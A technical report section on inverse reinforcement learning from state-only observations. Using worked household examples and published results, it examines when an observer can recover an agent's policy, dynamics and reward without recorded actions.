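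Kidambi, Chang and Sun (2021), in *MobILE*, make this point about inverse dynamics models, which infer an expert's missing actions from successive states. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a crossing was a walk is $\pi(\text{walk})/(\pi(\text{walk}) + \pi(\text{run}))$, so computing it requires the policy that the observer is trying to find. Kidambi and colleagues note that the inverse model is well defined only if the dynamics are injective, meaning that no two actions lead from the same state to the same next state, and that determinism doesn't guarantee this. A robot hand with more joints than it needs is a practical example, since countless combinations of joint forces can produce the same change of pose (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2019, *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*).

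Yang and colleagues also measure what an imitator misses. Let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when they are the same. For an imitator with policy $\pi$ and an expert $E$ in the same environment, they prove that

$$D\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\mu_E(s,a)\big) - D\big(\mu_\pi(s,s')\,\|\,\mu_E(s,s')\big) = D\big(\mu_\pi(a|s,s')\,\|\,\mu_E(a|s,s')\big).$$

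The left side is the mismatch in states and actions minus the mismatch in transitions. The right side measures how much the person and the imitator differ in which action lies behind a given transition. Suppose the person walks in 60% of minutes and runs in 20%, while the imitator does each in 40%. Their transitions match, so the mismatch in transitions is zero, but the mismatch in actions is about 0.12 for each minute in the hall. Comparing only transitions gives the imitator no signal to reduce the mismatch in actions.

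If the dynamics are injective, the disagreement is always zero and transitions are as good a target as actions. The doorway example shows that perfect matching does not require injectivity. In that example, a trip to the kitchen could be a walk or a run, but an imitator that exactly reproduces the frequencies of all three next states must also reproduce the policy.

In other cases, Yang and colleagues encourage the imitator to keep its states and actions as varied as possible, because this lowers an upper bound on the disagreement. They report consistent improvements over other action-free methods in seven simulated control tasks. In the hall, the same rule would favour walking and running equally often. That would be wrong for someone who walks three times as often as she runs, though it is a reasonable guess when nothing else is known.

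### When mechanics reveals the action

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They argue that in deterministic robot environments, learning without the expert's actions is almost equivalent to learning with them. Their proof also needs each feasible transition to have only one possible action, and they derive this from the equation of motion

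$$M(q)\ddot{q} + C(q,\dot{q})\dot{q} + G(q) = u.$$

Here $q$ gives the robot's joint positions, $\dot{q}$ their velocities and $\ddot{q}$ their accelerations. $M$ describes its inertia, $C$ the forces that arise from its motion, and $G$ gravity. The control input $u$, usually a set of joint torques, is the action. If the record includes positions and velocities, the observer can estimate the accelerations from the change between successive velocities. The observer then knows everything on the left and can calculate $u$.

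This works when the action is the net torque on each joint. It fails if two motors drive the same joint, because the equation gives only the sum of their torques, and 3 and −1 have the same sum as 2 and 0. The argument also requires velocities, which a slow camera may not supply. Yang and colleagues define injectivity as having a unique action for each transition. Cheng and colleagues require the same thing, although they say they have relaxed the condition because one action can produce many different transitions. They add a mechanical reason to expect that some robots meet the condition.

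Experiments tested the claim on six simulated tasks, comparing an algorithm that matches the expert's state-action pairs with a version that matches pairs of successive states. Averaged over five training runs, the two scored about the same. On a humanoid walking task, the algorithm with actions scored 4,765 and the one without scored 4,897, while the expert scored 5,600. On a running task with a two-legged "cheetah", the scores were 3,270 and 3,382, both far below the expert's 4,993. These results fit the theory for bodies whose torques can be calculated from their motion. But they measure how well the imitators performed, not whether anyone could recover the expert's reward for the actions themselves.

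### Costs that depend on the action

Kidambi and colleagues argue in a footnote that, without additional assumptions, a learner that sees only states cannot learn to minimise the expert's cost if that cost depends on the action. If two sequences of actions produce the same sequence of states, the learner doesn't know which to choose. Kidambi and colleagues give this example instead of a formal proof, and restrict their own method to costs that depend on states or on pairs of successive states.

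The table of walks and runs shows how large the resulting loss can be. Suppose the last row is true, and a robot with the same costs as the person learns to leave the hall in 80% of minutes but always runs. Its film would be identical to hers. She averages a reward of about 1.32 per crossing because she nearly always walks, while the robot gets −3.00. The gap would be wider if she ran less often, and the film sets no upper limit on it.

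One assumption that would remove this obstacle is the rank condition, which requires the actions' outcome distributions to be linearly independent at every state. The learner could then recover the expert's policy from unlimited demonstrations without actions and copy it, whatever the cost function depends on. In the hall example, even the poor microphone would be enough for this.

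## Rewards that depend only on states or transitions

Many environments fail the rank condition, but an assumption about the reward can replace it. If a soft-optimal demonstrator's reward depends only on states or transitions, an observer who knows the dynamics can learn as much about it from unlimited demonstrations without actions as he could if the actions were also recorded. The proof below was derived for this report from a standard property of exponential families.

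### Why the film determines the policy

With a transition reward, the value of an action is an average over the states it can lead to:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\big[r(s,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Let $\theta_s(s')$ be the term in square brackets divided by the temperature $\lambda$. The choice formula then becomes

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{\theta_s \cdot T(\cdot|s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta_s \cdot T(\cdot|s,a')}},$$

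where the dot stands for a sum over next states. The policies of this form, one for each choice of $\theta_s$, make up an exponential family. If we average the rows $T(\cdot|s,a)$ over her choices, we get the next-state distribution $T_\pi(\cdot|s)$, which is what the film shows. No two different policies in the family have the same average.

To see why, suppose that $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are both in the family, with weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and produce the same film. The difference between their logarithms is $(\theta - \theta') \cdot T(\cdot|s,a)$ plus a constant. Multiplying this by $\pi(a|s) - \pi'(a|s)$ and adding up over the actions gives

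$$\sum_a \big(\pi(a|s) - \pi'(a|s)\big)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi'(a|s)} = (\theta - \theta')\cdot\big(T_\pi(\cdot|s) - T_{\pi'}(\cdot|s)\big) = 0.$$

The constant drops out because both sets of probabilities sum to one. No term on the left can be negative, and a term is zero only if the two probabilities are equal, so the policies are the same.

Suppose the partition is up in the hall, no camera covers the doorway, and the person reaches the kitchen in five out of seven minutes. If we assume nothing about her reward, she could be walking in anywhere from 0% to 57% of the minutes. If she has a transition reward, the value of walking is halfway between the values of running and staying, because a walk has an even chance of either outcome. The probability of walking must therefore be the geometric mean of the other two probabilities. The only policy that satisfies this and matches the film is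 to run in four minutes out of seven, walk in two and stay in one.

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, reach a related result from the side of estimation. They look for the reward that makes the expert's recorded actions most likely. With $\lambda = 1$, they add up the log-probabilities of the expert's actions over a run, with discounting. On average, the values of later states cancel, as they do in potential shaping. For a state reward, this leaves

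$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V_r(s_0)\big],$$

where $V_r$ is the value function of a soft-optimal agent with the candidate reward $r$. The expert's actions have disappeared. Their Lemma 3 expresses the same thing as a gap between two value functions, the optimal agent's and the expert's. The expert's value function includes the entropy of her choices, which the film may not reveal, but this is the same for every candidate reward and so doesn't affect which one wins. The cancellation works for transition rewards too, since the film also shows the transitions.

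Lemma 3 specifies what data the estimate requires. The exponential-family argument shows that the resulting policy is correct, provided that the person's reward is of the assumed kind. Together they imply that an observer who assumes a state reward will, with unlimited data, get the same estimate with or without the person's actions, so the actions would be useful only for checking that assumption.

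Zeng and colleagues compared the two versions of their algorithm on five simulated robots, with a single expert run for each. The version with a state reward did better on two and worse on three. On the humanoid it scored 5,390, against 5,241 for the version whose reward could also depend on actions. On the four-legged ant it scored 4,675 against 4,984, and the gap grew to more than 500 points with five or ten expert runs. A penalty on the ant's actions could explain this gap, but the experiment didn't test for one.

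### Some transition reward fits any film

Film can never show that the assumption of a transition reward is false, which is a serious drawback. Suppose the person has an arbitrary action-dependent reward and takes every action with positive probability. Among all the policies that would produce the same film, consider the one with the most entropy in each state. Maximising entropy with a fixed average gives the exponential form above, so this policy has weights $\theta_s$.

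The observer can now build a reward. He chooses any value $v(s)$ for each state and adds a constant to each $\theta_s$ so that $\lambda \log \sum_a e^{\theta_s \cdot T(\cdot|s,a)} = v(s)$. The constant doesn't change the policy. He then sets

$$r(s,s') = \lambda\,\theta_s(s') - \gamma\,v(s').$$

A soft-optimal agent with this reward has the value function $v$ and produces the same film as the person, even if the person strongly dislikes some action. Film of a single environment therefore can't reveal that dislike.

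In the original hall, the person walks in 79% of her minutes and runs in 1%, because running reduces her reward by 3 units. The film shows only that she leaves in 80% of minutes. If the two rooms are equally valuable, a transition reward of 0.69 for each crossing fits the film perfectly, but it implies that she walks and runs equally often. Recorded actions would show the observer that this is wrong. With only the film, he does not find out until the partition goes up. Assuming that she receives the 0.69 on arrival, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, he predicts that she will reach the kitchen in 64% of minutes, but she reaches it in 40.5%.

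### How film can rule out a state reward

A state reward is a stronger assumption, and film can sometimes show that it is false. The reward for being in the hall is the same whatever the person does there, so it doesn't affect her choice. Her choice depends only on the value of the next room, which is the same wherever she came from.

Suppose the house also has a study and a landing, and that the hall and the landing each have one route to the kitchen and one to the study. From the hall, she goes to the kitchen four times as often as to the study, but from the landing she goes to each equally often. No state reward can explain both observations, because $\gamma\,(V(\text{kitchen}) - V(\text{study}))/\lambda$ would have to be $\log 4$ for the first and zero for the second. The study door may squeak on the hall side, which would be a transition reward, or she may have to crawl under a table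 to reach it, which would be an action cost. We can't tell which from the film.

Cao and colleagues give the general test. Choose one action $a_0$ for comparison. A state reward can explain the policy if and only if a single value function $V$ satisfies

$$\lambda \log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a_0|s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[T(s'|s,a) - T(s'|s,a_0)\big]\,V(s')$$

for every state and action. There are usually many more equations than unknown values, so most policies fail. An observer with only film can first calculate the policy as above, then apply this test. If it fails, he knows that no state reward fits the film. Cao and colleagues suggest that one could then use the least-squares solution, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small.

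Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because in the original hall the film supplies only one number, the rate at which she leaves, and any rate can be fitted by some state reward. A person who finds the crossing tiring would appear to like the kitchen less.

### When a state reward is identifiable

If the person does have a state reward, the film gives her policy, but several state rewards may still fit that policy. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu et al., 2017), which reported the disabled-ant experiment, gives a well-known condition for ruling out all but one of them, up to a constant. The condition is that every pair of states is linked, either directly or through a chain of other states. Two states are directly linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state.

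Links matter because a person's choices between two next states reveal the difference in the states' values. For example, suppose a person goes from home to one of two offices each morning and returns each evening, with one step for each half-day. Her choices show which office she prefers, and by how much. But she never chooses between home and an office, so home isn't linked to either. With $\gamma = 0.9$, we can add 9 to the reward for being at home and subtract 10 from the reward for being at either office without changing her behaviour, because $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$. If she could also stay at home for another half-day, all three places would be linked and the film would determine their rewards up to a constant.

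Fu and colleagues prove that a state reward recovered in this way leads to the right behaviour under any dynamics and, conversely, that only state rewards can be correct under all dynamics. *f-IRL* (2020) applies the first result to a method that matches how often the expert visits each state. Zeng and colleagues tested algorithms that learned a state reward from a healthy ant and used it to train a disabled one. Their own algorithm scored 188 and *f-IRL* scored 156, compared with 320 for training on the true reward, so the learned rewards were useful in the new body but clearly not exact.

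Links between states are not always enough to identify the reward. Cao and colleagues point out that if the demonstrator has only one action, all states may be linked, but we can infer nothing about her reward from her behaviour. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds cases in which the condition holds but the algorithm of Fu and colleagues fails to recover the reward, and proposes a condition on the rank of a transition matrix instead.

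Assigning the same value to every state always makes all the actions in each state equally good. Cao and colleagues show that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if no other assignment of values does this for every state at once.

A lift with three floors and two buttons shows that states can all be linked without meeting this condition. On every floor, the first button takes the person to floor 1, and the second takes her to floor 2 or floor 3 with equal probability. The floors are all linked because she can reach any of them from any other. But if floors 1, 2 and 3 have values of 0, 1 and −1, both buttons are worth zero on average. We could therefore raise her reward on floor 2 by one unit and lower it on floor 3 by the same amount, and she would press the same buttons. She may strongly prefer floor 2, but neither button lets her act on that preference. A third button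 that always goes to floor 2 would make the reward identifiable. Cao and colleagues show that their condition reduces to all states being linked when the dynamics are deterministic, or when the actions are varied enough to give every possible next state its own independent direction.

In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) instead use the fact that the task ends after a known number of steps. In a deterministic environment, a soft-optimal agent with $\lambda = 1$ follows each path with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward. Comparing how often the agent takes two paths from the same starting point gives the difference between their total rewards. With enough different paths, the observer can solve for the individual rewards, even if they depend on actions as well as states.

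Kim and colleagues' condition applies when the agent can eventually get from any state and action to any other. It requires that the lengths of the possible round trips have no common factor greater than one. Someone who must alternate between home and an office every half-day doesn't meet it, because all her round trips have an even length. Every path of a given length from home then includes the same number of half-days at home, so comparing these paths never reveals the reward for being there. If she can also stay at home, she meets the condition. Without discounting, comparing four half-days at home with the path home, office, home, office gives twice the difference between the two rewards. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who studies what a mouse values to build a maze in which the mouse can stay where it is.

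Their data include actions, but for a state reward the exponential-family argument applies at each step, so observing the states alone would be enough. The observer needs many runs and must know the final reward. Kim and colleagues set it to zero. Cao and colleagues allow any known final reward and extend the result to random transitions, provided the agent's plans can vary enough in how much time they spend in each state. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the agent has no such control because every action leads to every state with equal probability. An agent that gets 10 extra units of reward in one state then behaves exactly like one that values all states equally.

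### Why transition rewards are harder to determine

In the same environment, a transition reward is less constrained than a state reward, partly because of potential shaping. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to a transition reward gives another transition reward, so the potential of every state can be chosen freely. Adding it to a state reward usually gives a reward that depends on where the agent goes next, which is no longer a state reward. The exceptions are potentials with the same expected next value for every action, and these are the potentials that make Cao and colleagues' condition fail. In the commuter example, giving both offices a potential of 10 and home a potential of zero produces the changes of 9 and −10.

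The other reason is what Skalse and colleagues call $S'$-redistribution, where $S'$ is the next state. This is any change to the reward that keeps its average over next states the same for every state and action. In the lift with two buttons, we could give the person one extra unit of reward for arriving at floor 2 and take one away for arriving at floor 3. The average for the second button doesn't change, and neither does her behaviour.

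Skalse and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to redistribution and shaping. Their rewards can depend on the action as well as on both states, so each action can have its own redistribution. With a reward $r(s,s')$, the same change has to balance for every action, so fewer redistributions are possible. For instance, the third button would reveal the extra unit for floor 2. If the reward doesn't depend on the next state, no redistribution is possible.

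In the original hall, a state reward has two numbers and the film provides one constraint, so only an overall constant remains free. A transition reward has three numbers for the possible moves, so the film leaves two free, the same two that remained free with a complete record of her actions.

### When the agent chooses the next state directly

In 2007, Emanuel Todorov described a class of control problems with no list of actions. In each state, the agent directly chooses the probabilities $u(s'|s)$ of the next state. If she makes no effort, she drifts according to known probabilities $p(s'|s)$, the passive dynamics. Each step in a state costs $q(s)$, and she also pays for changing the drift. The price is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $u$ from $p$. Suppose she minimises her total expected cost until the task ends, without discounting. The lowest expected cost from state $s$ is then

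$$v(s) = q(s) + \min_u \sum_{s'} u(s'|s)\left[\log\frac{u(s'|s)}{p(s'|s)} + v(s')\right].$$

The best choice is to favour next states with low future costs:

$$u^*(s'|s) = \frac{p(s'|s)\,e^{-v(s')}}{G(s)}, \qquad G(s) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s)\,e^{-v(s')}.$$

Substituting this back gives $v(s) = q(s) - \log G(s)$. The equation for $v$ is normally nonlinear, but this one is linear in $e^{-v}$, so these problems are called linearly solvable.

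The film gives $u^*$ directly, so the observer can calculate

$$\log\frac{u^*(s'|s)}{p(s'|s)} = -v(s') - \log G(s).$$

Comparing two next states from the same $s$ gives the difference between their values of $v$. If the drift links all the states, this determines $v$ up to a constant. The state cost is $q(s) = v(s) + \log G(s)$, in which the constant cancels. For a state in which she can remain, the formula is even simpler:

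$$q(s) = \log\frac{p(s|s)}{u^*(s|s)}.$$

Suppose a person with no preference would stay in the hall in 60% of minutes, but the woman in the film does so in only 30%. Her reward for a minute in the hall must then be $-\log 2$, or about −0.69.

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, use this structure to recover the policy, the value function and the cost, whereas most earlier methods recovered only the policy. They say this is possible because the policy uniquely determines the other two. The derivation here also needs the links. For example, if a commuter's drift always alternates between home and an office, we still can't compare the two from the film.

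The inferred state costs depend on the control cost, which the model fixes in advance and the observer doesn't learn from the film. If her drift would have kept her in the hall in 30% of minutes rather than 60%, the observer would infer from the same film that the hall has a state cost of zero. If the figure were 20%, the inferred cost would be −0.41, and she would appear to enjoy being there. Doubling the control cost would double every inferred state cost.

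We can also describe this person as a soft-optimal agent with $\lambda = 1$, one action for each next state, and the transition reward $-q(s) + \log p(s'|s)$. Some transition reward always fits the film, but here the observer already knows $\log p(s'|s)$, so he only has to find the state cost $q(s)$.

The same assumption appears in continuous movement. *Multiscale Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Wavelets* (2016) uses a cost per unit of time of $q(x) + u^2/(2\sigma^2)$ for a single control $u$, where $\sigma$ measures the random noise. Over a short time $h$, a push of size $u$ shifts the average position by $hu$, while the noise has variance $h\sigma^2$. The divergence between the pushed and unpushed distributions is $(hu)^2/(2h\sigma^2) = hu^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which equals the control cost over that time. More noise therefore lowers the cost of a given push. In *Linearly Solvable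 Optimal Control* (2012), Dvijotham and Todorov say the key restriction is that noise and control must act in the same directions. A boat fits if the waves push it only in directions in which its engine can also push. Even then, rough water does not make fuel cheaper, so an observer who used this model could mistake the price of fuel for a preference about where to sail.

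## When the dynamics are unknown

So far, the observer has known where each action leads. Suppose now that he has only the film, and doesn't know what the person in the hall can do or what would happen if she did it. If her actions had been recorded, he could have learned the dynamics by counting how often each action led to each outcome. The missing actions therefore also leave him without the dynamics, unless he can learn them another way, such as from the laws of mechanics or from his own trials.

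### One action can explain any film

Suppose the person leaves for the kitchen in 60% of the minutes she spends in the hall. She may be choosing between going and staying, or she may have only one action, which takes her to the kitchen 60% of the time. If she has only one action, she never makes a choice, so the observer can learn nothing about her reward from her behaviour. The observer can explain any film this way, by treating the transition probabilities it shows as the dynamics of an agent with one action, and any reward is then consistent with the film.

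Assuming that she has several actions doesn't rule out any rewards. If all of them lead to the kitchen 60% of the time, the film looks the same whichever she takes, so every reward still fits, including rewards that depend on the action. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state made up for the missing actions when the observer knew the dynamics, but here it leaves every state reward possible.

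*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) gives the example of a video of a television whose channel keeps changing. The television may be broken, or someone off camera may be using a remote control, and the video could be the same in both cases.

Most observers would reject dynamics that leave a person no choices at all, but smaller mistakes about the dynamics can also produce the wrong reward. The film gives only the sum $\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,T(s'|s,a)$, which can be factored into a policy and dynamics in many ways. Any set of outcome distributions is possible if some weighted average of them matches the film. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, each state has $k-1$ unknown numbers in the policy and $k(n-1)$ in the dynamics, while the film supplies $n-1$. With 100 states and five actions, each state has 499 unknown numbers and 99 known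 ones. If the observer knew the dynamics, only the four numbers in the policy would be unknown at each state.

The following two explanations both fit the film of the hall:

| Explanation | Action | How often she takes it | Chance of reaching the kitchen | Inferred reward for a minute in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She comes and goes as she likes | Go | 60% | 100% | 0.96 |
| | Stay | 40% | 0% | |
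| A housemate keeps calling her | Headphones off | 25% | 90% | −1.39 |
| | Headphones on | 75% | 50% | |

In the second explanation, her only choice is whether to wear headphones, which are too small for the camera to pick up. She wears them in three minutes out of four, and they make her less likely to end up in the kitchen. The last column assumes that her state reward in the hall is zero, that she stays in the kitchen once she is there, and that $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. She likes the kitchen better than the hall according to the first explanation and less according to the second, and more film of her in the same hall can't show which is right.

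Schur uses a similar pair of factorings to prove that film of one person doesn't identify the dynamics. In both, the next state is equally likely to be either of two, and the person has two actions, one for each state. Each action leads to its state either every time, in the first factoring, or three quarters of the time, in the second, with the other state following otherwise. She takes each action half the time in both cases, so the factorings imply the same preference between the states but different amounts of control over which one she reaches.

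### Behaviour that changes while the dynamics stay the same

To rule out the possibility that people have only one action, the observer needs something that changes what they do without changing what their actions lead to. Hu and Xin use time. An executive who is about to retire may have less reason to work hard than she had ten years earlier, but hard work presumably still has the same effect on the firm. Suppose that, among firms with the same revenue this year, those whose executives are about to retire do worse next year. If the effect of hard work hasn't changed, the executives must be behaving differently, which they couldn't do with only one action.

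Their main theorem covers a person with two actions, here working hard and shirking, and a state that varies continuously, such as revenue. The next state must depend only on the present state and the action, in a way that doesn't change over time. The private shocks that influence her choices must not affect the next state directly, and they must be independent from one period to the next, given the state. Finally, the next state must have the form

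$$s_{t+1} = m(a_t, s_t) + \eta_t,$$

where $m$ is an unknown function and $\eta_t$ is random noise with a mean of zero. The noise must have the same distribution whichever action she takes. An action can therefore raise or lower the average outcome, but it can't make outcomes more variable.

For a fixed level of revenue this year, let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average revenue next year after hard work and after shirking, and let $p_t$ be the probability of hard work in period $t$. Next year's revenue then has mean $\mu_t$, variance $\nu_t$ and third central moment $\xi_t$ (a measure of how lopsided the distribution is), where

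$$\mu_t = p_t m_1 + (1-p_t)m_0,$$

$$\nu_t = (m_1-\mu_t)(\mu_t-m_0) + \mathbb{E}[\eta^2],$$

$$\xi_t = (m_1-\mu_t)(\mu_t-m_0)(m_1+m_0-2\mu_t) + \mathbb{E}[\eta^3].$$

The observer can measure the left-hand sides. He doesn't know the two noise terms, but they are the same in every period, so they cancel when he subtracts one period from another.

Suppose the mean, variance and third moment are 5, 4 and −6 for executives who are ten years from retirement, and 4, 5 and 0 for those in their final year. Subtracting the variances and rearranging gives

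$$m_1 + m_0 = \frac{(4-5) + (5^2-4^2)}{5-4} = 8.$$

With this sum, the difference between the third moments becomes $-2(15 - m_1 m_0) = -6$, so the product of the two averages is 12. Since they add up to 8, they must be 6 and 2. The mean of 5 ten years from retirement then implies that the executives work hard 75% of the time, and the mean of 4 in their final year implies 50%. The observer can also find the distribution of the noise, because the two periods mix the same two distributions in different known proportions.

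The equations don't determine whether hard work leads to 6 or to 2. Hu and Xin settle this by assuming that effort leads to better outcomes. Their method requires the mean to change between the two periods, which the observer can check from the data. But he would need the recorded actions to check directly that the dynamics have stayed the same.

People without a deadline may behave the same way year after year. For them, the observer needs some other variable that affects the reward but not the dynamics, such as how long ago the person in the hall last ate. If people also differ in lasting ways the observer can't see, he needs more periods of data, and at least five if those differences can change over time.

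A film of two rooms is harder to use because its state is discrete. Changing the probability of reaching the kitchen changes the shape of the outcome distribution, so the observer can't treat the noise as the same for both actions. Hu and Xin instead use two discrete outcomes that respond to the same hidden action and are otherwise independent, such as a firm's sales category and its safety rating. For a given current state, any correlation between the two outcomes must come from the action, so the observer can infer the action statistically. With only one discrete outcome, the film alone is not enough. The observer can also assume that the person is optimising a reward of a particular form, but this rules out only alternatives close to the true answer, and distant ones may still fit.

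### From choice probabilities to a reward

An observer who has recovered the policy and the dynamics knows as much about the reward as someone with recorded actions, so the $n$ free numbers from that benchmark remain. Hu and Xin choose a single reward by assuming it has the form $\omega s - \rho a$, where $a$ is 1 for effort and 0 for shirking, $\omega$ measures how much the person values a higher state $s$, and $\rho$ measures how much the person dislikes effort. They also assume that the random shocks to the reward follow the Gumbel distribution.

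In simulations with $\omega = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the estimates were reasonably close to the true values. In the simplest setting, they averaged 0.87 and 0.33 with 10,000 simulated histories of ten periods each, and 0.85 and 0.35 with only 100 histories. The errors were thus about as large with 10,000 histories as with 100, and the estimates of $\rho$ varied more from run to run with the larger sample. If sampling error were the only problem, both the errors and the variation would have shrunk with more data. The search may have stopped near its starting point when the data were scarce, in which case the accuracy of the small-sample estimates is little evidence of how well the method works. When the state had only two values, the estimated effort cost averaged 0.33, but its standard deviation was 0.23, about three-quarters of the true cost.

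### Effort by US governors

Hu and Xin applied their method to 142 US governors who served four-year terms between 1950 and 2000 and could not run for re-election. The state variable was the logarithm of state spending per person, and the hidden action was whether the governor exerted effort in a given year. In their June 2019 draft, the estimated probability of shirking was 60% in the first year, 66% in the second, 71% in the third and 78% in the fourth. Less than three weeks later, they re-estimated the model on the same data and found a rise from 54% to 77%. They described the increase as 31% in the first draft and 42% in the second. Neither draft gives standard errors for these probabilities. The abstract of their 2020 revision mentions the simulations but not the governors.

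The finding fits the theory that people work less when they have less to gain from it, but other explanations fit the same data. A state legislature may listen less to a governor who is about to leave. The same effort would then have less effect on spending in the fourth year, and the change would look like shirking because the model's dynamics are constant.

The meaning of "effort" is also uncertain. The model treats whichever action leads to higher spending as effort, so it would count a governor who worked hard to cut the budget as a shirker. At an average level of spending, the estimated formulas in both drafts predict almost the same spending next year after effort as after shirking. The two predictions differ by well over 10% only where spending is unusually low or high. The method cannot distinguish between two actions that have the same outcome, so it may be hard to infer from the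 data what governors did in states with typical spending.

Governors in a second term appeared to shirk much less than those limited to one term. In the June draft, the final-year shirking rates were 55% and 97%, respectively. Hu and Xin suggest that elections select more competent governors, who find effort easier. However, the governors limited to one term came from states with different election rules, and those states may have differed in other ways.

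### Many people under the same dynamics

Schur compares people instead of periods. If the channel changes equally often no matter who is watching, the television itself is probably responsible. If it changes more often for some viewers than for others, the viewers must be acting on it, as long as their identity affects the television only through what they do. The observer therefore needs film clips labeled by person, and the people must have different policies but face the same dynamics.

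For each state $s$, he can arrange what he sees in a matrix $P_s$, with one column for each person, containing the probabilities of that person's next states. This matrix is a product,

$$P_s = T_s \Pi_s,$$

where $T_s$ has a column of outcome probabilities for each action and $\Pi_s$ has a column for each person's policy. Finding two such matrices, with no negative entries, is a problem called nonnegative matrix factorisation. It usually has many solutions. Schur chooses the one that minimises $\det(T_s^\top T_s)$, the squared volume spanned by the actions' outcome distributions. This makes the actions' effects no more different from each other than the film requires.

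Schur proves that this solution is the true one, up to the order of the actions, under several conditions. The observer must know the number of actions $k$, and there must be at least $k$ people and $k$ states. The matrix $P_s$ must have rank $k$ at every state, so the earlier rank condition on the dynamics must hold. The policies must also be "sufficiently scattered".

With three actions, we can picture a policy as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for always taking one of the actions. The policies are sufficiently scattered if the shape they span contains the largest circle that fits inside the triangle and a technical condition that excludes borderline cases also holds. The circle touches the middle of each side, where the probability of one action is zero, so for every action there must be people who never take it in that state. With two actions, the condition requires one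 person who always takes the first and another who always takes the second. Soft-optimal people take every action at least occasionally, so they never meet the condition exactly, though Schur doesn't mention this.

The error can be large when nobody behaves this consistently. Suppose Anna leaves the hall in 80% of minutes and Ben in 20%, and both are choosing whether to go or stay. The smallest-volume solution treats these choices as chance. It gives them one action that leads to the kitchen 80% of the time, which Anna always takes, and another that leads there 20% of the time, which Ben always takes. If Anna is soft-optimal with $\lambda = 1$, going is actually worth $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ more to her than staying. But if she always took the same action, as she does in the smallest-volume solution, her preference for it would have to be infinitely strong.

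Adding someone who always leaves and someone who always stays would correct the answer. Hu and Xin don't need either person, because their assumption about the noise also corrects it.

The rank condition leads to the same loss that occurs when the dynamics are known. Walking and running to the kitchen have the same outcome, so comparing any number of people can reveal only the combined frequency with which each person does either. For such cases, Schur suggests reducing the number of actions to the rank, which recovers each distinct effect and the total probability of the actions that produce it. This works for the original hall but not with the partition up, because the rank is then smaller than the number of distinct effects. The reduced model would count each walk as half a run and half a minute of staying.

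### What a few labelled actions add

Even when Schur's conditions hold, the observer doesn't know what the recovered actions are. He may find that "action 1" usually leads from the hall to the kitchen, but not whether it is walking, crawling or riding a scooter. He also solves a separate problem at each state, so the same action may be labelled "action 1" in the hall and "action 2" on the landing.

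Schur shows that the numbering of actions must be the same everywhere if the possible states form one connected space, such as the positions on a floor, and each action's effects change gradually from one state to the next. Two actions with clearly different effects in one state can't swap numbers in a neighbouring state without a sudden jump in the effects attached to each number. So if a few labelled actions settle the numbering in one state, they settle it everywhere.

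If film shows only which room someone is in, each room is a separate piece of the space, and the observer would need action labels in every one. With three actions and ten rooms, the actions can be numbered six ways in each room, which gives about 60 million combinations. If the positions were connected, there would be only six possible numberings in total.

Labels don't make up for failures of the other conditions. If the people's policies are too similar, for instance, a few labels may identify the actions while the estimated effects of those actions are still wrong. Schur's theorem concerns unlimited film and doesn't establish how many labels a real dataset would need.

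Schur proposes a practical method in which neural networks estimate the dynamics and each person's policy. The training objective rewards a good fit to the film and a small volume, and penalises policies that become too similar. Fit alone isn't enough, because a model can fit the film even if all its actions have the same effect. A further term uses any available labels. Schur reports no experiments with this method, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works on simulated data or video.

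### How plausible the conditions are for video of people

Recordings of software come closest to meeting these conditions. In a video game, the same button usually does the same thing for every player, so who is playing affects the next screen only through the buttons they press. The number of buttons is known, and a game may have enough players that some never press a given button in a given situation. But different buttons can have the same effect, and an online player's connection speed may also affect what happens.

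Schur's method is less suitable for bodily movement. The same muscular effort moves a tall person and a short person differently, so identity affects the outcome directly, and the method would count differences in strength or skill as differences in choice. People also have no fixed list of $k$ actions, because muscle forces vary continuously. Comparing people works better when the action is a broad choice, such as which door to take, and everyone is similarly able to carry it out.

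Hu and Xin follow one person over time, which avoids differences between bodies, but a person's abilities can change as they tire. A warehouse worker near the end of a shift may have less reason to hurry, and each push may move the trolley less. Video of slower trolleys doesn't separate these two causes. The assumption about noise is doubtful too, because running can make a person's position more variable as well as changing its average. Hu and Xin can allow for continuous actions if there are two continuous outcomes that are independent given the action, but the positions of two joints in the same arm rarely meet this condition.

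Both methods also require that the state include everything relevant, and that there be enough footage of different people or periods in the same state. In silent footage, a scene in which a child has just called from the next room may look like any other. Even if the observer recovers the true dynamics, the person may have acted on mistaken beliefs about those dynamics.

### Rewards for actions without names

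If the reward depends only on states or transitions, the same reward still explains the observed state sequences after the actions are relabelled. Relabelling reorders the columns of the dynamics and the entries of the policy in the same way, so the state sequences are as likely as before.

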